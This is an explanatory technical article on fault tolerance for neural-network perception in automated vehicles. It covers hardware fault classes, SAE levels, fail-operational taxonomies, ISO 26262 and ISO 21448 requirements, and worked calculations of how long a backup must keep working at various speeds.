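# Fail-operational and fail-safe requirements for neural perception in automated driving

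## Neural perception, hardware faults and the ways a system can fail

When part of a fail-safe system breaks, the system stops doing its job and goes to a condition without unreasonable risk, while a fail-operational system keeps doing its job at full performance. In automated driving, these requirements are especially important for perception, the hardware and software that turn camera, radar and lidar data into a description of the road. Neural networks now do much of that work. A driver-assistance camera in an ordinary car can switch off when its computer malfunctions, since a person is there to steer. If nobody is driving, switching off perception leaves a vehicle moving at speed with no information about what is ahead.

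### From camera frame to steering command

An image sensor behind the windscreen converts light into a grid of numbers, commonly tens of times a second, and sends each frame over a cable to the vehicle's central computer. The main component of that computer is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines ordinary processors, a neural-network accelerator and memory control on one chip. Circuits on the SoC correct the frame's exposure and colour and write it to external memory. A processor core then starts the network on the accelerator, which performs many multiplications and additions in parallel.

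A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the products to produce activations, which go to the next layer. The weights of a whole network usually do not fit on the accelerator, so the chip keeps them in external memory and copies them in portions into small, fast buffers next to the multipliers. Activations occupy similar buffers and spill into external memory when a layer is large. Control logic manages these transfers using registers that hold the current position in the program, the addresses to read from and the size of each transfer.

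The last layer outputs scores and coordinates, and software on the ordinary processors turns them into a list of detected objects, such as a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and slightly to the right. Further software merges that list with earlier frames and data from the other sensors. The planner computes a path and a speed from the merged list, and motion control converts these into commands for the actuators (the steering, brakes and drive motors). If a flipped memory cell causes the network to miss a pedestrian, the list can be identical to one from an empty road, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives only the list.

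How long a fault does damage depends on where it occurs. *AFarePart* (2025), a method for splitting a network across accelerators, distinguishes activation faults (flipped bits in the input or intermediate results) from weight faults (flipped bits in the stored parameters). An activation fault normally lasts for one frame, during which a vehicle travels a little under a metre at 100 km/h and 30 frames a second. A flipped bit in the stored copy of a weight affects every frame until the memory is rewritten.

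Faults in control logic are harder to study. The usual simulations flip random bits in weights and activations, and *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that they cannot reproduce a flipped bit in a program counter or in the descriptor that tells the memory-transfer engine what to copy. Such a fault could plausibly send the accelerator to the wrong data or hang it. According to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), engineers often do not understand well how even a fault in plain data spreads through an accelerator. Testing a real chip in a particle beam is more realistic than simulation, but researchers can observe few of the signals inside the chip.

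### Kinds of fault

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a flipped bit. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as a wrong activation. A failure is the loss of the intended behaviour, such as when perception no longer reports a cyclist. Many faults never cause a failure. For example, a flip in the lowest bit of one activation may change a detection score from 0.912 to 0.911 and leave the object list unchanged.

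A transient fault leaves the circuit undamaged. Radiation, voltage noise or electromagnetic interference flips a bit, and rewriting the value or restarting the chip corrects the error. The effects of a transient fault can still last, since a flipped bit in a stored weight can impair perception for the rest of the trip.

A permanent fault is physical damage. The textbook example is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire or memory cell holds the same value regardless of its input. A stuck-at fault in a multiplier can corrupt every frame that passes through it, and restarting the system does not remove the fault.

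A systematic fault comes from a design mistake, such as a bug in the chip's logic or in the compiler that translates the network for the accelerator, and it is present in every copy of the product. A second identical computer helps protect against radiation or a worn-out chip, but it has the same bug.

A neural network can also misperceive a scene when the hardware is healthy. The chip computes exactly what the weights prescribe, but the answer is wrong, perhaps because the training data had nothing like an overturned lorry lying across two lanes. The car industry classes this problem as "safety of the intended functionality", covered by ISO 21448, whereas malfunctioning electronics fall under "functional safety" and ISO 26262. Doubling the hardware does not help with misperception, because identical networks on two healthy computers will both miss the lorry when given the same frame.

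### Silent and erratic failure

Perception can fail silently, giving no output, or erratically, giving wrong output. Silent failures are easier to handle. The planner should receive an object list at fixed intervals, so a simple timer can detect when one does not arrive. The timer cannot detect an erratic failure, in which the list arrives on time and in the right format but omits a pedestrian or includes a phantom vehicle in the lane. Much of fault-tolerant design consists of turning erratic failures into silent ones. A checker finds and blocks the wrong result, and another part of the system takes over.

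"Silent data corruption" is a wrong result that no hardware check reports. "Silent" refers to the missing alarm, not to missing output. Because the system keeps producing output, silent data corruption produces erratic failure.

### Who must act when something breaks

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. For fault tolerance, it is more useful to read the levels as an assignment of duties than as a scale of how clever the car is. The duty that matters most here is the "fallback", the response to a breakdown or to leaving the conditions for which the designers built the feature. The levels describe the role the design assigns to each party, so a person assigned the role of driver keeps it even when ignoring the road.

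At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it and must take over immediately when needed. Perception at this level, as at Level 1, can therefore be fail-safe by shutting off. SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 steering feature that loses a camera and can no longer detect lane markings reliably. The feature displays a message and disengages at the same time, immediately returning steering to the driver.

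Levels 3 to 5 have an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without supervision. At Level 3, a "fallback-ready user" must still take over on request. This person need not watch the road but has to be receptive, as people can notice a fire alarm without watching for it. In the standard's example, a radar sensor fails and the ADS can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the user gets ready. Perception therefore has to keep working for a short time after a fault, even when a human is available to take over. Some Level 3 systems can also stop by themselves in certain conditions, such as when a shoulder is free, but Level 3 does not guarantee this in every case.

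At Level 4, the ADS must perform the fallback itself within the area and conditions it was built for. Everyone on board may be a passenger with no role in the driving. In SAE International's example, when a computing module fails, the ADS switches to a redundant module and uses it to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 ADS must also perform the fallback itself, but it has no such limits on where and when it can drive.

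A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that leads to it is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) distinguishes stops in the traffic lane, including a plain straight stop, from stops on the road shoulder. The draft regulation on automated driving that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments in July uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. Under the proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is fully stopped with its parking brake on, and may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

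These end states are not equally safe. A car stopped in the fast lane at night may have reached the best condition still available to it and yet be in serious danger. SAE International also describes a last resort below the minimal risk condition, called a failure mitigation strategy. This is a vehicle function, outside the ADS, that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path if a Level 3 user never responds or a catastrophic failure incapacitates the ADS.

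### What "fail-operational" means

Engineers use "fail-operational" for several different behaviours. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites 22 publications on automated vehicles that use such terms without defining them. Neither ISO 26262 nor SAE's levels document supplied a definition. Some definitions of "fail-operational" require a core of the function to survive long enough to reach a safe stop, while others require normal operation to continue at full capability. One industry white paper required only that a fault not lead to a safety-related situation. Outside the car industry, a definition for real-time computing requires only "a minimal level of service" after a failure. A supplier and a carmaker could therefore agree to the same requirement with quite different computers in mind.

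Stolte and colleagues replace this with four tests, applied in order: whether a fault is present, whether the system is still in a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its specified function, and whether its performance is at least nominal. They write *f* for the combination of faults present and combine the safety and function tests into one number, the operability *o(f)*. It is 1 if the system is safe and provides its function, 0 if it is safe but does not, and −1 if it is unsafe.

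| Fault present? | Operability *o(f)* | Performance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | At least nominal | Operational |
| Yes | 1 | At least nominal | Fail-operational |
| Yes | 1 | Below nominal | Fail-degraded |
| Yes | 0 | Function has ceased | Fail-safe |
| Yes | −1 | Does not matter | Fail-unsafe |

Nominal performance is the performance specified for a fault-free system, which may be below the hardware's maximum. For perception, someone has to choose a measure, such as detection range or the share of pedestrians detected within a given delay. Without one, nobody can distinguish fail-operational from fail-degraded perception.

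The scheme omits "fail-silent". Most authors use the term for a component that is guaranteed to produce no output after a failure, but Stolte and colleagues treat silence as one possible defined state of a fail-safe system. They add that when a component normally transmits continuously, sudden silence is itself information.

Their main example is a steer-by-wire system, in which electronics alone connect the steering command to the wheels. Two motors, A and B, drive the same steering rack, and a control unit divides the required torque between them. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces it into a torque-free state. Motor A is fail-safe because it stops working without causing harm, but the classification of the steering system as a whole depends on motor B.

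Suppose the vehicle needs 10 units of torque in either direction and motor A fails. If motor B can supply 10 alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational, and the two healthy motors together had twice the nominal torque. If motor B can supply only 6, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 6 units are enough to steer the vehicle safely, perhaps at lower speed. If they are not enough, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A failed as its designers intended. This example assumes that the control unit survives the fault and that motor A goes limp. If motor A instead failed erratically and kept pushing to the left, motor B would have to counteract it.

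The label is therefore clear only when the system level is stated. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with a Level 4 vehicle. Its normal driving function, which includes perception and planning, is fail-unsafe because faults may leave it unable to keep the vehicle safe. A separate emergency-stop function with its own obstacle detection then brings the vehicle to a halt, so the ADS as a whole is fail-safe. This requires the selector that switches between the two functions to be fail-operational. It also requires the final stopping place to be a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues assume without proof. Under the taxonomy, the vehicle is not fail-operational because it gave up its mission, although many writers would call it that because it went on driving after the fault.

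Designers also need to state which fault combinations the label covers. Car designers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a steering system that is fail-operational for any single motor fault may be fail-unsafe for two. Overlooking one combination within the range they claim to cover is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system.

That standard is hard to meet for a neural accelerator. A network with 25 million eight-bit weights has 200 million weight bits, so it has 200 million possible single-bit faults and about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs of them, not counting faults in the activations or control logic. Stolte and colleagues concede that treating faults as separate, countable items may not be practicable in real complex systems, and they had not tried the taxonomy in series development. Anyone specifying such a chip will have to group the faults, for instance by the part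 they affect and by whether they cause silence or wrong output, and then state which label is required for each group.

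## Deciding where stopping is not enough

An engineer who has to specify fault tolerance starts by analysing what could go wrong on the road, before anyone has chosen a chip. ISO 26262 calls this procedure a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and Schildbach (2018) describes the steps in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. The engineer lists the ways a function can malfunction, considers each one in a range of driving situations, rates the resulting hazards, and writes a safety goal for each hazard that matters.

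### Rating the loss of perception

A perception system can fail by producing no output or by producing wrong output, and the list of malfunctions has to cover both. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, applies four guide words to every function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For an object list, these would mean a list that never arrives, a phantom vehicle, a missing pedestrian, and a pedestrian who appears in some frames but not others.

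The situation matters as much as the malfunction. Nobody is hurt if the perception system outputs a blank object list on an empty, straight road. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that perception errors cause collisions only in critical situations. How often these occur depends on speed, road, traffic density and time of day. Analysts therefore describe situations in some detail. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018), for example, describes an automated vehicle taking an exit in a tunnel at 30 to 90 km/h, with the driver properly seated and a crossing ahead.

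Each combination of malfunction and situation gets three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the situation occurs, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), judged for an average driver in suitable condition. If none of the three is zero, the engineer adds them up. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Losing perception on a motorway with nobody driving is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If a supervising driver made the situation controllable enough for a C1 rating, the same fault would total 8 and get ASIL B.

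Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, carried out such an analysis for the central computer of an automated vehicle. Schorn rated permanently missing real objects ASIL D. Permanently reporting phantom objects was rated ASIL B, because needless braking might injure people but seemed unlikely to kill them. Schorn rated missing or wrong output for at most three frames ASIL C. One of the resulting safety goals allows object recognition to miss objects in no more than three frames per second.

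Schorn identified the malfunctions by brainstorming, and almost every row of the analysis groups motorway, town and country roads together. This is too coarse for deciding where stopping is enough. A car that loses perception at 30 km/h gets the same rating as one that loses it at 130 km/h. The mild rating for phantom objects also seems lenient for a motorway, where needless hard braking can cause a lorry to hit the car from behind. A finer analysis quickly becomes long. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) derived five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements just for keeping a vehicle in its lane.

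An ASIL grades the rigour of development but specifies no times. A fault-tolerance requirement must also state how soon a replacement has to take effect (the fault-tolerant time interval) and how long the replacement then has to keep working. That second period would be zero if switching off were always safe, and Schildbach criticises ISO 26262 for tacitly assuming that it is.

### A fault at 130 km/h

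A car 2 m wide is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, in the middle of a 3.75 m lane. If all its perception stops at once, the simplest response is to brake in the lane. Braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, takes *v*/*a* = 36.1/4, or about 9 seconds, and covers *v*²/(2*a*) = 36.1²/8, or about 163 m.

Something has to steer during those nine seconds. Suppose the steering freezes straight ahead just as the road enters a curve of 1,000 m radius. After travelling a distance *s*, the car is roughly *s*²/2*R* from the lane's centre. A 2 m wide car in a 3.75 m lane has (3.75 − 2)/2 = 0.875 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after √(2 × 1,000 × 0.875), or about 42 m, which takes 1.2 seconds. Braking barely helps, because the car loses only about 5 m/s in that time. If it continued straight until it stopped, it would end up about 13 m outside its proper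 path.

The car could instead hold its last steering angle. Schorn prescribes this, together with an emergency brake, for the permanent loss of two of the three sensor types. It works only while the curvature stays the same. If the curve of 1,000 m radius ended abruptly in a straight, the car would again reach the line after 42 m. Motorway curves usually straighten gradually, and with a 100 m transition the car would reach the line after about 81 m, or 2.2 seconds, which is still far short of nine seconds.

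A more serious alternative is to store the path that the planner computed just before the fault and follow it using wheel-speed and rotation sensors. A stored path can include the curve, but a constant heading error of only 0.3 degrees would use up the whole 0.875 m margin by the end of the braking distance. The path also cannot account for a queue that comes into view after the fault. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) therefore combines a reconstructed emergency path with sensing and a collision check.

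The fault-tolerant time interval is at most 1.2 seconds, and the usable time is shorter because the car is already drifting sideways when the replacement takes over. The replacement has to stop the drift before the car reaches the lane line. After 0.5 seconds the car is 0.16 m off centre, and a sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s² beyond what the curve needs will keep it in the lane. After 1 second it is 0.65 m off centre and needs an extra 3.8 m/s². With the 1.3 m/s² for the curve itself, the total is 5.1 m/s², a violent swerve that may be close to the limit of tyre grip on a wet road.

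Half a second is therefore a sensible limit for detecting the fault, switching over and producing a new steering command. Industry limits can be shorter. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) gives a fault-tolerant time interval of 200 milliseconds for activating the fallback in a BMW driving system. In the example above, the car would drift less than 3 cm in that time.

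Wrong output can leave less time than missing output. If perception wrongly detects a 500 m curve on a straight road and the car steers into it, the car reaches the line after 30 m, or 0.8 seconds. Time can also be short near obstacles. *The missing link* (2021) analyses a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and should brake comfortably to a halt 4 m behind it. In the worst case, a single 0.48-second interruption in braking, beginning 19.65 m away, is enough to cause a crash. This is shorter than the 1.2 seconds on the motorway curve, even though the speed is less than a third as high, because the car is already close to the obstacle and the calculation assumes that it accelerates during the interruption. The engineer has to calculate the available time for each situation and design for the shortest.

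The remaining decision is how long the replacement must keep working. A ten-second handover, which regulators have prescribed for some Level 3 systems, covers 361 m at 130 km/h. If nobody responds and the car then brakes in its lane, the total is 19 seconds and 524 m. A car that tries to reach the hard shoulder from the middle lane might slow to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², make two lane changes of five seconds each and then brake at 4 m/s². That takes about 23 seconds and 490 m, not counting any wait for a gap in the traffic. If there is no shoulder and the next exit is 5 km away, driving there at 60 km/h takes five minutes.

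This car must therefore regain perception of the lane's course and the obstacles ahead within about half a second, and keep it for 20 to 30 seconds. Steering and braking must keep working too. Stopping on the shoulder also requires a view to the side and behind. The replacement perception can have a much shorter range than the original, since stopping from 80 km/h takes only 62 m, but it must work at the higher speed until the car has slowed. Fail-degraded perception, as defined in Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy, is enough.

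### How much a driver can help

At Level 2 the backup is the supervising driver. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel would feel the car running wide on the curve above and could plausibly correct it in the second or so available. *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, a risk assessment by Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, describes the loss of vigilance at Level 2 as a dilemma. The better the system drives, the less the driver may be watching when it stops. Letting Level 2 perception switch itself off is defensible only if something keeps the driver attentive.

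A Level 3 user may be reading when the fault occurs. If they take five seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer, a car at 130 km/h will have travelled 181 m, more than four times the distance in which it left its lane. The user can take over for the rest of the journey but cannot react in time to handle the fault itself. Meyna and colleagues call the Level 3 driver an unreliable fallback, available only for a certain period. Controllability during the first seconds is therefore C3, as it is for an empty car.

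A Level 4 car does not have to wait for a handover to a driver, so the required period of continued operation can be shorter than at Level 3. A car that brakes in its lane at once needs nine seconds rather than nineteen. However, there may be nobody on board who can drive it off the carriageway afterwards, so where it stops matters more. Looking for a better place to stop uses up the time saved by not waiting for a handover.

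### Other vehicles and other roads

The table applies the same braking rate of 4 m/s² to seven situations. The speeds are illustrative.

| Situation | Speed | Time and distance to stop | Danger of an immediate stop | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle | 15 km/h | 1.0 s, 2 m | Small | Brakes and the last checked path |
| Traffic-jam system | 60 km/h | 4.2 s, 35 m | Moderate, higher once the jam clears | Forward view until the stop; longer for a handover |
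| Motorway pilot | 130 km/h | 9.0 s, 163 m | Leaving the lane, then fast traffic from behind | Lane and forward view for 20 to 30 s |
| Heavy truck | 80 km/h | 5.6 s, 62 m | As for the car, with a larger obstacle | The same, plus a place wide enough to stop |
| Tunnel | 80 km/h | 5.6 s, 62 m | No shoulder, poor escape routes | Lane and forward view to the exit or a lay-by |
| Level crossing | 18 km/h | 1.3 s, 3 m | A train | Enough to clear the tracks, about 3 s |
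| Unprotected turn | 18 km/h | 1.3 s, 3 m | Oncoming traffic hits the side | Enough to finish the turn, about 4 s |

Almost none of the shuttle's functions have to keep working after a failure. For speeds under 10 mph (16 km/h), the depot study puts stopping distance below 10 m and rates collision impact as low. It treats an impact at 25 mph (40 km/h) as potentially life-threatening, so "low speed" here means close to jogging pace.

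At 60 km/h, a car using the traffic-jam system stops in 35 m, which is less than the 42 m it can travel with frozen steering before it leaves its lane on the 1,000 m curve. For this lane and braking rate, a car that loses perception and brakes promptly stops within its lane at speeds up to about 66 km/h. On a 250 m curve, the limit falls to about 47 km/h. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* describes Audi's 2017 traffic-jam pilot, which worked only up to 60 km/h on motorways. Nothing suggests that Audi chose the limit from this calculation, but a system restricted in this way can handle a loss of perception much more easily than a motorway pilot can. It must still detect what is ahead, because a vehicle can cut in during the four seconds of braking.

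A truck 2.55 m wide has 0.6 m to spare on each side. On the same curve, it crosses the line after about 35 m, or 1.6 seconds at 80 km/h. A 40-tonne truck at that speed has roughly seven and a half times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 130 km/h. Pulling over may not solve the problem, since a shoulder 2.5 m wide will not hold the whole truck. A tunnel may have no shoulder at all, and driving the last kilometre to the exit at 60 km/h takes a minute.

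The level crossing and the unprotected turn (a turn across oncoming traffic without a signal holding it back) do not fit the pattern of higher speed and longer operation. The car could stop in 3 m, but stopping inside either one is the wrong response. If the danger zone of a level crossing is 10 m deep and the car is 5 m long, the car needs 15 m to get clear, which takes three seconds at 18 km/h. A level crossing is the only specific place where Schorn's analysis says that standing still could be catastrophic. In a turn with 20 m left to clear, the car needs four seconds, and an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 56 m in that time. In both places, the car should stay where it is if the fault occurs before it enters, and finish if it is already committed.

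### Whether to stop in the lane

The case for a prompt stop is strongest when the car is slow. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) mostly criticises the practice, but explains that a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. At 15 km/h the car stops within 2 m, on road that perception had checked before the fault. The function that stops it can be extremely simple. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020), the most basic emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the vehicle.

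Such a function is also far easier to verify. The engineer has to show that the trigger works, that the brakes respond and that both have power. To verify a pull-over, the engineer must also show that the car can find the shoulder, judge a gap, notice a fast motorcycle behind it and abandon the manoeuvre halfway if necessary. All of this relies on perception, part of which has just failed. A car that has stopped cannot swerve into the neighbouring lane, but Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, warn that a faulty car trying to reach the shoulder could do so and finish in a worse position.

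A stopped car can itself be a hazard. Tandon and colleagues object that the case for stopping assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and they collect incidents in which robotaxis blocked traffic lanes and emergency vehicles. The assumption is risky on a motorway because stopping distances are much longer at high speed. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 118 m to stop from 130 km/h, compared with 13 m from 30 km/h. The danger also lasts much longer than the stopping manoeuvre. If a car stands for 15 minutes in a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, 250 drivers will approach it, and each has to notice it in time.

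Kröger and Brettin write that a stop in a motorway lane is "usually not considered safe", even when it is the least risky option left. This also weakens the argument from verification. Tests of a simple stopping function can prove that the car will stop, but not that it will be safe once stopped, because that depends on how other people drive.

Much of the disagreement about prompt stops disappears once the road is specified. In a slow queue or on a quiet street, a prompt stop is the better choice because the speed difference is small and other drivers expect stationary vehicles. On a free-flowing motorway, it should be the last resort. How long the car waits to be recovered also matters. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging a stopping place by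 its risk, how often the system stops there and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

The trade-off can be written as a rough rule. Let *r* be the risk per second, *t* the time needed to reach the shoulder and *T* the time the car will then stand. Driving on is worthwhile if

*r*(moving) × *t* < [*r*(lane) − *r*(shoulder)] × *T*.

With *t* = 20 seconds and *T* = 15 minutes, the degraded drive is the better option as long as its risk per second is less than 45 times the extra risk per second of standing in the lane. This strongly favours moving on, but good values for these risks are lacking, and Kröger and Brettin describe their ranking of the options as purely illustrative.

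The result can change depending on what still works after the fault, since *r*(moving) becomes very large if the car is blind. Meyna and colleagues divide functional limitations into four classes. They regard stopping in the car's own lane as imperative when the limitation is "great" or "very great", and consider lane changes towards the shoulder only when it is low to moderate. If a single fault can blind the car completely, the car will have to stop in its lane even on the roads where that is most dangerous. The designer can add enough redundancy to prevent this or keep the system off such roads. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping the system off roads where no acceptable stop is possible, even if it could otherwise drive there.

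None of this justifies finishing the trip, because the car may have no further backup once the first channel has failed. In the BMW system, a second failure during fallback operation leads directly to loss of the driving function. If the remaining channel fails at a constant rate, it is 180 times as likely to fail during an hour's driving as during a 20-second manoeuvre. A short manoeuvre also permits cheaper equipment. Aircraft use three full channels with a voter, which Fu and colleagues consider too expensive for cars. They propose a safety channel with fewer sensors and simpler algorithms. Schmid and colleagues require ASIL D for normal driving but only ASIL B for the fallback, arguing that slowing down limits the risk. The lower requirement therefore depends on the car slowing down, and would not justify another hour at 130 km/h on the fallback.

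Fu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a vehicle could need several minutes to find the safest place to stop, and they provide for further degradation during that time. Gyllenhammar and colleagues likewise argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different degrees of damage. A motorway driving system might aim for the next exit while most of its perception works, for the shoulder if it loses more, and for a stop in its lane if its perception is no longer good enough to change lanes.

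## What the standards and regulations require

If an automated car loses its main perception on a motorway, a backup must take over within about half a second and then work for 20 to 30 seconds. No standard or regulation states the requirement in this form, so the engineer has to assemble it from documents with different scopes. ISO 26262 covers how rarely faulty electronics may cause a hazard. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers components that learn from data. For the automated vehicle as a whole, ISO/TS 5083 mainly covers how to develop it, and UL 4600 mainly covers how to argue that it is safe. All five are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Regulations determine whether a manufacturer may put the vehicle on the road, and they legally require that it be brought to a stop after a failure.

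### Hardware targets in ISO 26262

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. The ASIL from the hazard analysis determines how rigorous the development must be to guard against systematic faults such as software bugs. It also determines three numerical targets for random hardware faults, which radiation and wear cause.

To calculate these, engineers sort faults by their effect on a safety goal. A single-point fault violates the goal directly, in a part that has no safety mechanism (a circuit or program that detects faults or limits their effects). A residual fault also violates it directly, but in a part whose safety mechanism misses the fault. A latent fault does no harm alone and goes unnoticed, so it remains until a second fault makes it dangerous. A failed error checker is a typical example, because it has no effect until perception produces a wrong result that the checker should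 have caught.

If λ is a failure rate, the first two targets are ratios:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ single-point + λ residual) / λ total

latent fault metric = 1 − λ latent / (λ total − λ single-point − λ residual)

The third target is an absolute rate, the average hourly probability over the vehicle's operating life that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL D |
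|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| Hourly failure target | Below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | Below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |

The ASIL B values are recommendations. Developers may also derive the hourly target from field experience with a similar, trusted design.

A hypothetical perception SoC has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, or one fault per million hours. At ASIL D, no more than 10 FIT may be single-point or residual. Of the other 990 FIT, at most 99 may be latent. At ASIL B, the limits are 100 FIT and 360 FIT. The hourly target can be stricter than the percentages. A chip with 2,000 FIT could meet the 99% requirement and still have 20 FIT of single-point and residual faults, twice the ASIL D allowance. That allowance also has to cover the camera, the cable and the power supply, because it applies to the safety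 goal, not a single chip.

### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 lets a developer replace one demanding requirement with two that can be less strict, which is called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, or one at ASIL D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. Each part must satisfy the original requirement on its own. The developer must also show that the two are independent enough that no single cause makes both fail, which is hard to do for similar computers in the same car.

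ASIL decomposition is attractive for neural perception because it is unclear how anyone would develop a large network to ASIL D. A carmaker might instead assign ASIL B to a camera network and ASIL B to a separate radar and lidar channel. This lowers only the rigour of development. The hardware metrics and the hourly failure-rate target for the safety goal stay at ASIL D, so two ASIL B chips are not allowed 100 FIT each.

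It is easy to decompose the wrong requirement, because a two-channel design that helps meet one requirement can make another harder to meet. Two channels can share the requirement that the planner never receives an object list with a pedestrian missing. The computer must block the output whenever the channels disagree, so that either channel can stop a wrong list. If the planner must always receive a usable list, the same design makes matters worse, since a fault in either channel stops the output and two channels have about twice as many faults as one. To share this second requirement, each channel must be able to supply a usable list alone, and the system must be able to determine which channel is still right.

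The ASIL B rating of the BMW fallback described earlier does not come from decomposition, because it depends on the car slowing down.

### Can a standard built around a safe state require a car to keep driving?

ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk, and that mode can be a degraded one. Schildbach criticizes the standard for tacitly assuming that switching off is safe. This describes how engineers have mostly used the standard better than it describes the text. The assumption comes from the safety goals. For driver assistance, these usually forbid a wrong action, such as unrequested steering, which a switched-off system cannot take.

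The metrics rest on the same assumption. If the only safety goal is to avoid wrong object lists, the 1,000 FIT chip can meet the ASIL D percentages by detecting 990 FIT of its faults and shutting down each time. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for 500 hours a year, would then have about 50 shutdowns annually. These are mostly a nuisance when a driver is at the wheel, but in an empty car at 130 km/h, each one is the hazard that the previous section rated S3, E4 and C3.

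The remedy is a second safety goal that forbids the loss of perception while the vehicle needs it. At ASIL D, total loss must then stay below 10 FIT, and the single chip misses that target by a factor of 100. A second chip closes the gap if its own faults are noticed. If it also has 1,000 FIT, fails independently, and undergoes a complete test every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.05% of the time on average, so the first chip will fail without a working backup at a rate of 0.5 FIT. If nobody tests the backup during a vehicle life of 10,000 hours, the rate rises to 5 FIT, half the limit. The chance that a healthy backup fails during a 30-second stop is negligible by comparison.

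The 2018 edition added guidance on such cases in Part 10, under the heading of safety-related availability. The developer identifies the vehicle states in which losing a function is hazardous, then specifies what must keep working until the vehicle has left them. The vehicle may leave such a state by slowing down, for example to about 66 km/h, the speed from which the car on the earlier curve could stop blind inside its lane.

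The standard calls the driving between the reaction to a fault and the arrival in a safe state "emergency operation". The emergency operation tolerance time interval is how long this can last without unreasonable risk. For the motorway car, the fault-tolerant time interval covers the 1.2 seconds before it leaves its lane, and emergency operation covers the 20 to 30 seconds that follow.

ISO 26262 therefore lets a developer specify that a system must keep working, but does not require the developer to do so. Part 10 is informative, so a developer can ignore it and still conform. None of the standard's tables gives a duration for emergency operation or a minimum performance for degraded perception. If the hazard analysis omits the loss of perception, or assumes that a driver will cope with it, all the later safety work can be correct and the car can still lose perception on a motorway. An assessor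 should check for an availability goal before examining the metrics.

ISO is preparing a third edition, planned for around 2027. Until it is published, specifications should use the 2018 edition, and contracts signed now should state which edition applies.

### Wrong answers from healthy hardware

A target of 10 FIT allows one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. If a neural network running on a fault-free chip made an equally dangerous mistake once every million hours, these mistakes would be 100 times as frequent as the allowed hardware failures, and the car would still meet every hardware target.

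ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification, limits of performance and foreseeable misuse. It does not cover how a system survives a broken chip. The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an oddly shaped load, and either improves the system or restricts where it may drive. The developer keeps searching after launch because some hazardous conditions will still be unknown. The standard leaves the developer to decide how many hazardous mistakes are tolerable.

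The developer of a fallback has to repeat the ISO 21448 work for the degraded mode, at the speeds and in the weather where a handover can happen. A backup channel with one camera and one radar will have triggering conditions that the main channel lacks. For example, the backup might fail in rain that the full sensor set handles well, and a fault can occur while it is raining.

### Learned components and the whole vehicle

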